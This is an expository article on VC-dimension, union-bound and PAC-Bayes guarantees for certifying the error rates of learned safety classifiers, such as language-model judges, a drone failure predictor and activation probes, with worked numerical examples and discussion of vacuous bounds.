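# VC-dimension and PAC-Bayes guarantees for learned safety classifiers

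## What does it mean to certify a safety classifier's error rate?

A safety classifier is a learned function that labels an input or an output as safe or unsafe. Companies that deploy language models use such classifiers to screen prompts and replies, and roboticists use them to stop a machine before it does damage. Safety classifiers make mistakes, and nobody can count the mistakes they will make on future cases. Statistical learning theory partly solves this problem. It uses a classifier's errors on a finite sample of labelled cases to derive an upper limit on the error rate over new cases from the same source, along with a probability that the limit holds. Bounds based on the VC dimension and PAC-Bayes bounds are two families of such results, and both extend a short argument about a finite list of classifiers.

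### A judge and a failure predictor

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are language models, often called judges or guardrails, that read a user's prompt and another model's response and label the pair safe or unsafe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned judges from these two families on four labelled datasets, ranging from 792 cases to 300,567 (BeaverTails). They then computed an upper limit on each judge's error rate.

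Robots can also use safety classifiers. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained a failure predictor for a small drone that flies between obstacles using depth images. In simulation, the neural network that steers the drone crashed it in 25.3% of randomly generated obstacle fields. The failure predictor runs alongside this network, receives 20 images a second, and uses the latest four to output either "success" or "failure". A "failure" output triggers an emergency stop. The drone needs about half a second to slow down, so an alarm helps only if it comes at least about ten images before the crash.

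In both examples the cases come from a distribution, meaning a source that yields each possible case with some fixed probability. For the drone it is a distribution over obstacle fields. For the judge it depends on the prompts that users send and on the model that answers them, including that model's system prompt and sampling settings. The true error of a classifier, written $R$, is the probability that it mislabels a new case from the distribution. $R$ is unknown. The empirical error $r$, the fraction of a given sample that the classifier mislabels, is something one can count. (To mislabel here is to disagree with the reference label. If the annotators had a poor idea of what is harmful, a low $R$ only means that the classifier agrees with them.)

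Errors come in two kinds. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of truly unsafe cases that the classifier labels safe: crashes with no alarm beforehand, harmful replies that the judge lets through. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of truly safe cases that it labels unsafe. True error mixes the two according to how common danger is:

$$R = (\text{miss rate}) \times (\text{share unsafe}) + (\text{false alarm rate}) \times (\text{share safe}).$$

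A predictor can therefore have a low $R$ and still have a very high miss rate. On the drone's obstacle fields, a predictor that never raised an alarm would have a true error of 25.3% but a miss rate of 100%.

The basic bounds also need the sample to be i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each case is drawn from the same distribution, unaffected by the other draws. Successive camera images from one flight fail this condition, since each looks much like the one before. Farid and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a whole flight as one case. The predictor is right about a flight if it raises an alarm before a crash, or if it raises no alarm during a flight that ends without a crash. Obstacle fields drawn independently then give independent cases, even though the images within each flight are correlated.

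A certificate is an upper limit on the classifier's error rate, computed from $n$ labelled cases called the certification sample. It comes with a confidence parameter $\delta$, the probability we accept of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the certificate is false. Lamb and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.05 throughout, for 95% confidence.

### One classifier, fixed in advance

If a single classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the certification sample, its error rate $r$ on that sample is an average of $n$ independent draws, each 1 if the classifier errs and 0 if it does not. The expected value of $r$ is $R$. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits how far such an average is likely to be from its expected value, and Alquier (2021) derives a certificate from it in a few lines in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*.

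The inequality states that for any $t > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tn(R-r)}\right] \le e^{nt^2/8},$$

where the expectation is over the draw of the sample. The difference $R - r$ is the amount by which the sample understates the true error, and the exponential makes large understatements count heavily. Next comes Markov's inequality, a general fact: a positive quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. If $R$ exceeds $r$ by more than $s$, then $e^{tn(R-r)}$ exceeds $e^{tns}$, and so

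$$P(R > r + s) \le e^{nt^2/8 - nts}.$$

This holds for every positive $t$, so one may pick the $t$ that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is $t = 4s$, which gives $e^{-2ns^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ yields the certificate. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled prompt–response pairs and a judge it chose beforehand. The judge mislabels 60 of them, so $r$ is 6%. With $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.039, and the team can state with 95% confidence that the judge's true error is at most 9.9%. Four times as many cases would halve the margin to 1.9 percentage points. The formula includes neither the size of the judge nor the difficulty of the task.

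### Why the argument fails after selection

The guarantee requires a classifier settled on beforehand, but training picks a classifier because it does well on data. Abu-Mostafa's Caltech lecture *Is Learning Feasible?* (2012) therefore describes the guarantee for one fixed classifier as verification rather than learning, and illustrates the difference with coins. A fair coin tossed ten times has about a 0.1% chance of coming up heads every time. If 1,000 fair coins are each tossed ten times, the chance that at least one of them shows ten heads is about 63%.

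Each coin can stand for a classifier that guesses at random, and each head for a correct guess on one of ten labelled cases. All 1,000 classifiers have a true error of 50%, but more often than not the best performer will have made no mistakes on the sample. Hoeffding's formula with $n = 10$, $r = 0$ and $\delta = 0.05$ would then certify its error as at most 39%, which is false. The formula also fails if the best performer made a single mistake, so for the best of 1,000 it fails almost every time. For one coin chosen in advance, it fails about 1% of the time, well within the 5% allowed. The difference is that the sample used to certify the best performer was also used to choose it.

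### The union bound

The fix is to use a larger margin, so that with high probability no classifier on the list has a true error rate that exceeds its measured rate by more than the margin. The guarantee then holds whichever classifier the team picks and however it chooses.

Let the list, called the hypothesis class, contain $M$ classifiers. For each of them separately, the probability that its true error exceeds its empirical error by more than $s$ is at most $e^{-2ns^2}$. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. This fact is the union bound, and it needs no assumption about how the events overlap. So the probability that any of the $M$ classifiers breaks the margin is at most $Me^{-2ns^2}$. Setting that equal to $\delta$ gives the following guarantee: with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $M$ classifiers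 at once,

$$R \le r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Alquier calls the $\ln M$ term "the price to pay" for learning which of $M$ predictors is best. For a coin with no errors in ten cases, the corrected certificate is an error rate of at most 70%, which is true but nearly useless because ten cases are too few to certify much more.

Choosing from a short list loosens the certificate moderately. Suppose the team with 1,000 labelled pairs had tried 1,000 combinations, pairing ten versions of the judge's instructions with 100 alarm thresholds each, and kept the one with the fewest errors, again 60. The certificate would rise from 9.9% to 13.0%. With a million combinations, it would be 15.2%. To get back to 9.9% with 1,000 combinations, the team would need about 3,300 labelled pairs and the same 6% empirical error on them.

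The team has to write down the list before it sees the sample. If it looks at the errors and then adds a new set of instructions to fix them, the bound no longer covers the result. The same is true if the team tries many options and reports only the last few.

The union bound is also loose. Two neighbouring thresholds label nearly every case alike, so a sample that gives a misleading error rate for one will usually do so for the other, but the bound adds the probabilities of the two errors as if they never occurred together.

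### How to read "with probability 95%, error at most 10%"

In this statement, the 10% refers to obstacle fields the drone has yet to meet, and the 95% refers to the certification sample. If a hundred teams each drew their own 1,000 cases from the same distribution and computed a certificate by the same method, we would expect at least 95 of the certificates to be true.

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) uses an example that separates the error a guarantee allows from the chance that the guarantee fails. Someone draws a sample from an urn holding a vast number of marbles to find out which types it contains. The sample may miss rare types, so the aim is for the types drawn to account for all but 1% of the marbles. An unlucky sample may fall short even of that, so the required probability of success is set above 99% rather than at 100%. By Valiant's formula, about 2,900 draws are enough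 for ten types, however common or rare each type is. Theorists call such results "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to the chance of an unlucky sample, and "approximately" to the marbles whose types the sample missed.

The 95% describes how often the certification method succeeds over repeated samples, not the probability that this particular certificate is true. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes the procedure, which is random because it depends on the sample, from the interval it produces, which is fixed once observed. The judge's true error is also fixed, so it is either below 9.9% or not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* adds that even this long-run success rate requires all the assumptions behind the calculation to be correct, and that attaching a probability to a single result takes further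 assumptions about which values were plausible beforehand. For a safety classifier, the assumption most at risk is that deployed cases come from the same distribution as the sample, and a new system prompt for the monitored model is enough to break it.

A PAC certificate is nonetheless stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average over samples. Standard conformal prediction, another way to attach guarantees to learned predictors, gives the averaged kind. Farid and colleagues ran it on a toy problem with a target error of 5%. The average error over many training sets met the target, but many individual predictors did not. The average therefore gives little assurance to an engineer who has one dataset and will deploy one predictor. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) makes the same distinction and describes the ideal guarantee as one that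 holds for nearly every possible draw of the training data.

However, the PAC certificate only bounds an average over the new cases. A judge with a true error of 9.9% may be almost perfect on English prompts and wrong every time on prompts in a language that makes up 5% of the traffic. Those errors add five percentage points to $R$, and the certificate can still be true. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) discuss the same gap for prediction intervals, where people want a guarantee for a given individual but get one for the population. They note that exact guarantees for individuals are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. The team could certify the error rate for that one language by collecting a labelled sample in it, but that rate would again be an average, over the speakers of the language.

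### Vacuous bounds

A bound is vacuous when it is too loose to exclude anything, as with "error at most 100%". The formula for $M$ classifiers can even produce values above 100%, and easily does for large neural networks. Lamb and colleagues computed certificates for models fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original model and trains a comparatively small set of added weights. On BeaverTails, storing those weights took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, even after compression. If every string of 0.8 million bits counts as a possible classifier, $M$ is $2^{800{,}000}$, and the union-bound margin is 96 percentage points even with more than 300,000 labelled cases. At 28 million bits, the margin is 568 points.

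Lamb and colleagues used a tighter bound than this one, but their certificate for standard LoRA on BeaverTails was still 1.000, which is vacuous. Certificates for a heavily compressed variant they call LoRA-GT were between 0.169 and 0.226. Yet the standard LoRA judges were more accurate on test data by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. A vacuous bound therefore means only that the method of proof could not rule out a bad classifier, and is not evidence that the classifier is bad.

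An error bound below 100% may still be of little use. Random guessing between two labels has an error rate of 50%, and always answering "safe" has an error rate equal to the share of unsafe cases. For the drone, Farid and colleagues certified a true error of at most 12.8%, below the 25.3% error of a predictor that never raises an alarm. The error they measured in simulation was 10.1%.

### Origins

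The union bound gives no useful guarantee when the class is infinite, and even a single threshold that can take any real value produces an infinite class. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had drafted a solution by July 1966, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, supplied the proofs. They started from Bernoulli's classical theorem, by which the observed frequency of an event approaches its probability. The theorem covers one event at a time, but they observed that many applications require judging a whole class of events from the same sample. They replaced $M$ with the number of different ways the class can divide up a finite sample. The VC dimension, which bears their initials, governs how fast that number can grow as the sample gets larger.

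Valiant, a computer scientist, defined learnability as requiring both a probably approximately correct result and a procedure that reaches it in a feasible number of steps. Certificates keep the first requirement but mostly drop the second, since they apply to a finished classifier however long it took to train.

The union bound includes the same $\ln M$ term for every classifier. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999) instead lets the user weight the classifiers by plausibility before seeing the data, so that classifiers with more weight get a smaller term. The guarantee holds even if the weights turn out to be a bad guess. McAllester offered these theorems as an alternative to the VC dimension.

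## What does VC dimension guarantee, and why is it too weak for large networks?

Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the ways a class of classifiers can label a sample, and that number can be small even when the class is infinite. For example, a judge might give each reply a danger score and raise an alarm above some threshold. On $n$ replies with different scores, the threshold only determines how many of the highest-scoring replies trigger the alarm, so there are $n+1$ possible labellings.

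### Shattering and the growth function

The growth function of a hypothesis class, written $\Pi(n)$, is the largest number of different labellings that its classifiers can produce on any $n$ cases. It is at most $2^n$, the number of ways to give each of $n$ cases one of two labels. For thresholds it is $n+1$. A class shatters a set of cases if it can produce every labelling of them. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one.

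Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can label a single case either way, but no threshold flags the lower of two scores without also flagging the higher. Rules that flag scores inside an interval have VC dimension 2, since no interval contains the outer two of three scores without the middle one. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) shows that axis-aligned boxes in $k$ dimensions have VC dimension $2k$. In these examples $d$ equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not true in general. Classifiers that output the sign of a sine wave have one parameter, the frequency, and can shatter arbitrarily large sets.

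The growth function of a class with finite $d$ equals $2^n$ up to $n = d$ and then slows down sharply. This is the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which Sauer and Shelah published independently in 1972, shortly after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. For $n \ge d$,

$$\Pi(n) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i} \le \left(\frac{en}{d}\right)^d.$$

We can prove the limit by setting one case aside and counting the labellings of the other $n-1$. Some of these labellings determine the label of the missing case, and others allow either label. The total for $n$ cases is therefore the number of labellings of $n-1$ cases, plus the number of those that allow either label. The labellings that allow either label can shatter at most $d-1$ cases, because the class also shatters any set they shatter with the missing case added, and it can shatter at most $d$ cases. So the limit for $n$ cases and dimension $d$ is the limit for $n-1$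 and $d$ plus the limit for $n-1$ and $d-1$. The binomial coefficients appear because Pascal's triangle follows the same rule.

With $d = 11$ and 1,000 cases, the class can produce at most about $2\times10^{26}$ labellings. There are about $10^{301}$ conceivable ones.

### From counting labellings to a bound

We can't simply replace $M$ with $\Pi(n)$ in the union bound, because two classifiers that agree on the whole sample can still disagree elsewhere and so have different true errors. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by introducing an imaginary second sample.

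The argument is easiest for classifiers that make no mistakes on the sample. Suppose some classifier in the class has a true error above $\varepsilon$ but labels all $n$ sample cases correctly. If we draw $n$ more cases, and $n$ is at least $2/\varepsilon$, the classifier has a better than even chance of mislabeling at least $\varepsilon n/2$ of them. So the probability that such a classifier exists is at most twice the probability that some classifier in the class makes no errors on the first half of $2n$ cases and at least $\varepsilon n/2$ on the second half.

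Only $2n$ cases now matter, and on these the class can produce at most $\Pi(2n)$ patterns of errors. Shuffle the $2n$ cases at random. For a given pattern with at least $\varepsilon n/2$ errors, the chance that every error lands in the second half is at most $2^{-\varepsilon n/2}$, much as for a run of coin tosses that all come up heads. Adding over the patterns gives

$$P(\text{some classifier with } R > \varepsilon \text{ makes no errors}) \le 2\,\Pi(2n)\,2^{-\varepsilon n/2}.$$

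The exponential eventually beats the polynomial $\Pi(2n)$, however large $d$ is. Blumer and colleagues turned this inequality into a sample size. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class that makes no errors on the sample has a true error of at most $\varepsilon$, provided that

$$n \ge \max\left(\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{2}{\delta},\ \frac{8d}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

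They also showed that a finite VC dimension is necessary. If $d$ is infinite, no sample size is enough for every distribution.

Most trained classifiers do make some errors on the sample. A similar argument then gives a bound on the gap between true and empirical error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every classifier in the class,

$$R \le r + \sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\left(d\ln\frac{2en}{d} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

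Vapnik later reduced the constant from 8 to essentially 1. With either constant, the margin shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, whereas for error-free classifiers the limit $\varepsilon$ shrinks almost in proportion to $1/n$.

Both bounds hold for all classifiers in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence. The training sample can therefore also serve as the certification sample, and the bounds apply whichever algorithm did the training. They also hold for every distribution of cases, so we don't need to know the distribution to use them.

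### A linear probe on a model's activations

A linear probe is a monitor that takes little compute to run. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and raises an alarm if the total is positive.

A probe with $k$ inputs has VC dimension $k+1$. It can shatter the set containing the point where every input is 0 and the $k$ points where one input is 1 and the rest are 0, because the constant determines the label of the first point and each weight can then set the label of one other point. It cannot shatter any set of $k+2$ points. By Radon's theorem, any such set can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and a flat boundary cannot separate those groups.

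Suppose the model has 4,096 activations at the chosen layer, so that $d = 4{,}097$, and a team wants an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The formula of Blumer and colleagues gives

$$\frac{8\times 4{,}097}{0.01}\times\log_2 1{,}300 \approx 3{,}277{,}600 \times 10.344 \approx 33.9 \text{ million}$$

labelled examples, all of which the probe must get right. With ten inputs, $d$ is 11 and the answer is about 91,030. The confidence term is only about 2,100 in both cases, so the team could demand 99.9999% confidence at no extra cost.

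Loose approximations in the algebra account for part of both figures. Solving the inequality for $n$ numerically, with the Sauer–Shelah bound in place of $\Pi(2n)$, lowers them to about 11.4 million and 32,000. The ratio between them hardly changes, because it comes from the VC dimension.

The figure of 32,000 examples applies only if the team chooses the ten inputs without looking at the labelled examples. If the team searches all 4,096 activations for the best ten, the class is the union of about $4\times10^{29}$ small classes, one for each choice of ten. The number of choices enters the bound only through its logarithm, so the number of examples needed rises only to about 53,000.

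The full probe has a VC dimension of 4,097, and with that many training examples or fewer, it can usually fit any labels, including random ones. A perfect score on 1,000 training examples is therefore no evidence that the activations contain anything about danger.

The guarantee is much weaker if the probe makes errors in training. For a probe with ten inputs and 91,030 training examples, the bound exceeds the training error by 10.4 percentage points with the constant 8, or by 3.7 points with Vapnik's sharper constant. Reducing this gap to one point would take about 1.5 million examples even with the sharper constant. For the 4,096-input probe, a dataset the size of BeaverTails (300,567 labelled cases) gives a gap of 81 points, or 29 with the sharper constant.

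### How few examples could ever be enough?

A large sample size might only reflect a poor proof. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, showed that the dependence on $d$ is real. Any algorithm that is to reach an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, whatever the distribution, needs at least

$$\frac{d-1}{32\,\varepsilon}$$

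examples, if $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/8 and $\delta$ at most 1/100. Unlimited computing power does not help.

Their proof builds a hard-to-learn distribution over $d$ points that the class can shatter. One point has probability $1-8\varepsilon$, and the other $d-1$ share the remaining $8\varepsilon$ equally. Most draws then produce the common point, and a sample smaller than the limit will usually contain at most half of the rare ones. Because the class shatters the points, the labels of the rare points seen carry no information about the labels of the unseen ones. The algorithm can only guess on those, so its error exceeds $\varepsilon$ too often.

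For the 4,096-input probe at 1% error and 99% confidence, the lower limit is 12,800 examples, while 33.9 million are enough. The true worst-case requirement lies between these two numbers, which differ by a factor of about 2,600 because of loose constants and a logarithmic factor. The logarithmic factor is sometimes unavoidable for algorithms that pick any error-free classifier from the class.

The hard distribution looks a little like safety traffic, with one overwhelmingly common harmless case and many rare cases that each have to be learned separately. But the lower bound applies to guarantees that must hold for all distributions, and real activations may be far easier to learn from. If dangerous and harmless prompts are well separated along one direction, a few hundred examples could be enough for a probe to learn to tell them apart, and the VC bound would not reflect this.

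### Certifying one step of a black-box system

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applies a VC bound directly to a safety problem. The system's next state depends in an unknown way on its present state and a random disturbance. The problem is to determine whether a system that is now inside a given safe set will still be inside it one step later.

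Engineers often answer such questions with a barrier function $h$, which assigns a number to each state: negative outside the safe set, zero or positive inside. Suppose that for every safe state and every disturbance

$$h(\text{next state}) \ge \gamma\, h(\text{present state}),$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Then $h$ cannot turn negative in one step, and the system stays safe. When the dynamics are unknown, one can check the condition only on observed transitions.

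Wu and colleagues turn the check into a classifier. Given a candidate barrier function and a slack $\xi \ge 0$, the classifier flags a transition if $h(\text{next}) < \gamma\, h(\text{present}) - \xi$. Each setting of the barrier function's parameters and of the slack yields one classifier, and together they form the hypothesis class. An optimiser then looks for the setting with the least slack that flags none of the $N$ sampled transitions. If it succeeds with $\xi = 0$, the procedure issues a certificate. By a VC bound for classifiers with no errors on the sample, the probability that a new transition violates the condition is at most $\alpha$, with confidence $1-\delta$, if

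$$N \ge \frac{5}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac{4}{\delta} + d\,\ln\frac{40}{\alpha}\right).$$

(This is somewhat sharper than the formula of Blumer and colleagues. It would give 17 million examples for the 4,096-input probe.)

Setting $\alpha = \alpha_1\alpha_2$ splits the overall guarantee into a limit on the fraction of bad states, $\alpha_1$, and a limit on the probability of a violation from each of the other states, $\alpha_2$. If more than a fraction $\alpha_1$ of states had a violation probability of at least $\alpha_2$, the overall violation probability would exceed $\alpha$. So at least $1-\alpha_1$ of the safe states have a probability of at least $1-\alpha_2$ of staying safe for one step. With both limits set to 5%, $\alpha$ is 0.25%, which requires a sample 20 times larger than an overall 5% guarantee does, even before counting the logarithmic factor.

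Wu and colleagues never run the VC method in their experiments. They run alternatives based on scenario optimisation, a theory of convex optimisation problems whose constraints come from random samples. If the barrier function is linear in its $m$ parameters, that theory requires only

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m + 1\right).$$

The number of parameters is no longer multiplied by a logarithm, and the reduction in required transitions grows with the number of parameters. In the first example, a two-dimensional system with four parameters, scenario optimisation used 15,053 transitions at a confidence of $1-10^{-6}$. The VC formula, with $d = m+1$, would have required about 127,000. In a seven-dimensional example with 128 parameters, the corresponding figures are 114,253 and about 2.5 million.

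The simplest scenario method certified five of nine numerical examples. In the first, none of the 1,000 simulated successors of each of a million states left the safe set. A conventional method that used the equations had failed to find a barrier function for this example. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the scenario method also certified a speed controller meant to keep a car between 20 and 60 km/h. The method failed for a car following another at a distance of 5 to 15 metres, even when Wu and colleagues allowed $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ to be as high as 50%. A variant that averages the barrier function over disturbances did produce a guarantee there, with a one-step safety probability that varied by state and averaged about 84%.

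Another variant samples several disturbances for each state, which helps when a simulator can restart from the same state. With 1,000 states and one disturbance each, Wu and colleagues could certify that 80% of states had at least an 80% chance of staying safe. Ten disturbances per state raised that minimum chance of staying safe to 96%.

The fraction $1-\alpha_1$ is a share of the safe set's volume. Wu and colleagues argue that the guarantee can be applied again at every time step, but acknowledge that it does not cover whole trajectories. A system that drifts towards the edge of the safe set could spend most of its time in the uncertified 5%.

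The VC method remains useful for barrier functions that are not linear in their parameters, where the scenario formula does not apply. Wu and colleagues mention neural networks as one option, but a network's VC dimension is usually very large.

### The VC dimension of networks and transformers

Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network computes a piecewise linear function. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian, 2019) shows that, up to constant factors, the VC dimension of such networks with $W$ weights in $L$ layers lies between $WL\log(W/L)$ and $WL\log W$. Because both bounds include a factor of $L$, the VC dimension of a deep network can be much larger than its number of weights.

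Language models use a different architecture, the transformer, in which an operation called attention lets each position in a text draw on the others. Several papers studied its VC dimension in 2026. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proved an upper bound of order $LW\log(TW)$ for input length $T$, and a lower bound of order $LW\log(TW/L)$. A longer input therefore adds very little to the VC dimension. The proof covers hard attention, where each position attends only to the highest-scoring positions. Once those positions and the set of active ReLU units are fixed, the output is a polynomial in the weights, and a classical theorem limits how many sign patterns a set of polynomials can have.

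Real language models use softmax attention, which spreads weight smoothly over all positions and involves exponentials. In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that the VC dimension of a fixed architecture with softmax attention grows at most as the fourth power of the input length. Their best lower bound is linear. They mainly study what transformers cannot compute, and the constant in their upper bound depends on the architecture, so the result does not readily give a sample size. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) also uses a VC-dimension bound to study expressive power, specifically how closely a transformer of a given size can approximate smooth functions.

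These results imply that a better calculation would not show that a large network has a small VC dimension, because the lower bounds nearly match the upper bounds for piecewise linear networks and hard-attention transformers. A judge with eight billion weights and 32 layers has $WL \approx 2.6\times10^{11}$, almost a million times the number of cases in BeaverTails, and no plausible constant factor in the bounds would make up that difference.

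If $d$ is at least $2n$, the class can produce all $2^{2n}$ labellings of $2n$ cases, and the growth of $\Pi(2n)$ cancels the benefit of a larger $n$. The margin is then $\sqrt{16\ln 2}$, or 333 percentage points, and 118 points with Vapnik's constant. Both exceed 100 points, so the bound is vacuous whatever the data look like.

Fine-tuning with LoRA reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. A finite class of $M$ classifiers has a VC dimension of at most $\log_2 M$, because shattering $d$ cases takes at least $2^d$ classifiers. Lamb and colleagues' most compact standard LoRA judge on BeaverTails is stored in 0.8 million bits, which can encode at most $2^{800{,}000}$ classifiers, so the VC dimension is at most 800,000. That bound is still more than twice the number of labelled cases.

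### Networks that fit random labels

These calculations leave open whether training ever uses a network's full capacity. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested this by replacing the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories, with random ones. An image classifier with about 1.6 million weights still learned every label, but its accuracy on new images was about 10%, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% accuracy on the training images but scored about 86% on new ones.

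Training can therefore reach classifiers that have zero empirical error but very high true error. A uniform bound over all the classifiers training can reach must hold for these too, so it cannot certify the good network either. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard safeguards against overfitting, such as penalising large weights, improved the good network only modestly, and that it worked without them.

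A guarantee for the good network must therefore depend on something other than the size of the class, such as the data, the training algorithm or the weights that training produced. Over the next two years, many researchers tried to use these factors to shrink the class, for example by counting only networks whose weights stay close to their starting values.

### Can uniform convergence fail altogether?

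Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that even shrinking the class of classifiers as far as possible can fail to give a useful bound. They kept only the classifiers that the training algorithm outputs on typical samples. In some cases a uniform bound over this class is still almost 100%, although every classifier in it has a true error close to zero.

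Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a small part that reveals the label and a very long part that is random noise. Training adds or subtracts each input according to its label, so the weights contain the signal and a trace of the noise from every training case. The noise in new cases is almost unrelated to the noise in the training cases, so this trace hardly affects predictions on them, and the classifier is nearly always right.

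Suppose we reverse the sign of the noise in every training case and leave the signal and labels alone. The new sample is exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is equally likely to point either way. But the memorised noise now counts against the correct label, so the classifier gets every case wrong. The same is true for almost every training sample. A uniform bound must cover the gap between true and empirical error for all retained classifiers on nearly all samples, so it must cover classifiers paired with their reversed samples, where the gap is close to 100 percentage points.

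Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units trained to distinguish two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified the moved points, even though it did well on fresh random ones. They also showed that several published bounds grew as the training set grew, while the measured error fell.

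The example has an obvious weakness when applied to certification. The twin sample overestimates the classifier's true error, while a certificate only has to rule out underestimating it. A one-sided bound would avoid the problem, since all the retained classifiers have low true error. However, this requires knowing in advance that their true error is low, which is essentially what the certificate was supposed to establish.

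Two replies in 2020 offered less circular solutions. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compared the trained classifier with a surrogate, a related classifier that depends on fewer details of the sample. If the surrogates belong to a class with a good uniform bound, and each has an error close to that of the classifier it replaces, the trained classifier also gets a guarantee. They applied this method to an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, showed that a uniform bound restricted to predictors that fit the sample perfectly and have small weights can explain why learning succeeds in a linear regression problem where the usual two-sided bound cannot.

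That restriction resembles the error-free bound of Blumer and colleagues, which also covers only classifiers that make no mistakes on the sample. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument therefore rules out one standard form of uniform convergence, but not every argument that uses it. However, the replies analyse simplified problems with known distributions, and they don't give an error bound that a team could apply to a language-model judge. The non-vacuous certificates that exist for large networks mostly come from PAC-Bayes bounds, which loosen as training moves further from a prior, or from held-out labelled cases.

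## How does a PAC-Bayes bound work?

The union bound gives each of $M$ classifiers an equal share, $\delta/M$, of the allowed failure probability. McAllester's advance weighting makes the shares unequal: classifier $h$ gets $\pi(h)\delta$, where the weights $\pi(h)$ add up to 1. The shares still add up to $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $h$ at once,

$$R(h) \le r(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

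A classifier with a weight of one half adds 0.7 to the numerator, and one with a weight of one in a million adds 13.8. The list can be infinite, as long as the weights add up to 1. But a network's parameters can take any real value, and a continuous distribution gives each exact setting a weight of zero, which makes the margin infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by certifying a distribution over classifiers as a whole.

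### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The prior $\pi$ is a probability distribution over classifiers that the team fixes before seeing the certification sample. The posterior $\rho$ is a distribution the team chooses afterwards, usually concentrated on classifiers that do well. The names come from Bayesian statistics, where a formula computes the posterior from the prior and the data. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that PAC-Bayes bounds don't require such a formula. Any training procedure may produce the posterior.

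The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\left[\ln\frac{\rho(h)}{\pi(h)}\right].$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a judge has 1,000 possible alarm thresholds and the prior weights them equally. A posterior that puts all its weight on one threshold has a KL divergence from the prior of $\ln 1{,}000 = 6.9$, the same as the union bound's $\ln M$. A posterior spread evenly over 100 neighbouring thresholds has a KL divergence of $\ln 10 = 2.3$. If the neighbours label nearly every case alike, spreading the weight hardly changes the error rate. The PAC-Bayes bound can therefore be tighter than the union bound, which treats similar classifiers as unrelated.

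For neural networks, a common choice is to add Gaussian noise to the parameters. Let the prior have its centre at the starting parameters $w_0$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the posterior at the trained parameters $w$, with standard deviation $s$. For a network with $W$ parameters,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) = \frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{W}{2}\left(\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2} - 1\right).$$

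If $s=\sigma$, the second term is zero, and the KL divergence depends on how far training moved the parameters, regardless of how many there are. If the network tolerates only a tenth of the prior's noise, the second term is 1.8 nats per parameter, or 1.8 million nats for a million parameters. Large networks can therefore have a small KL divergence, but only if they tolerate a lot of noise.

### Deriving the bound

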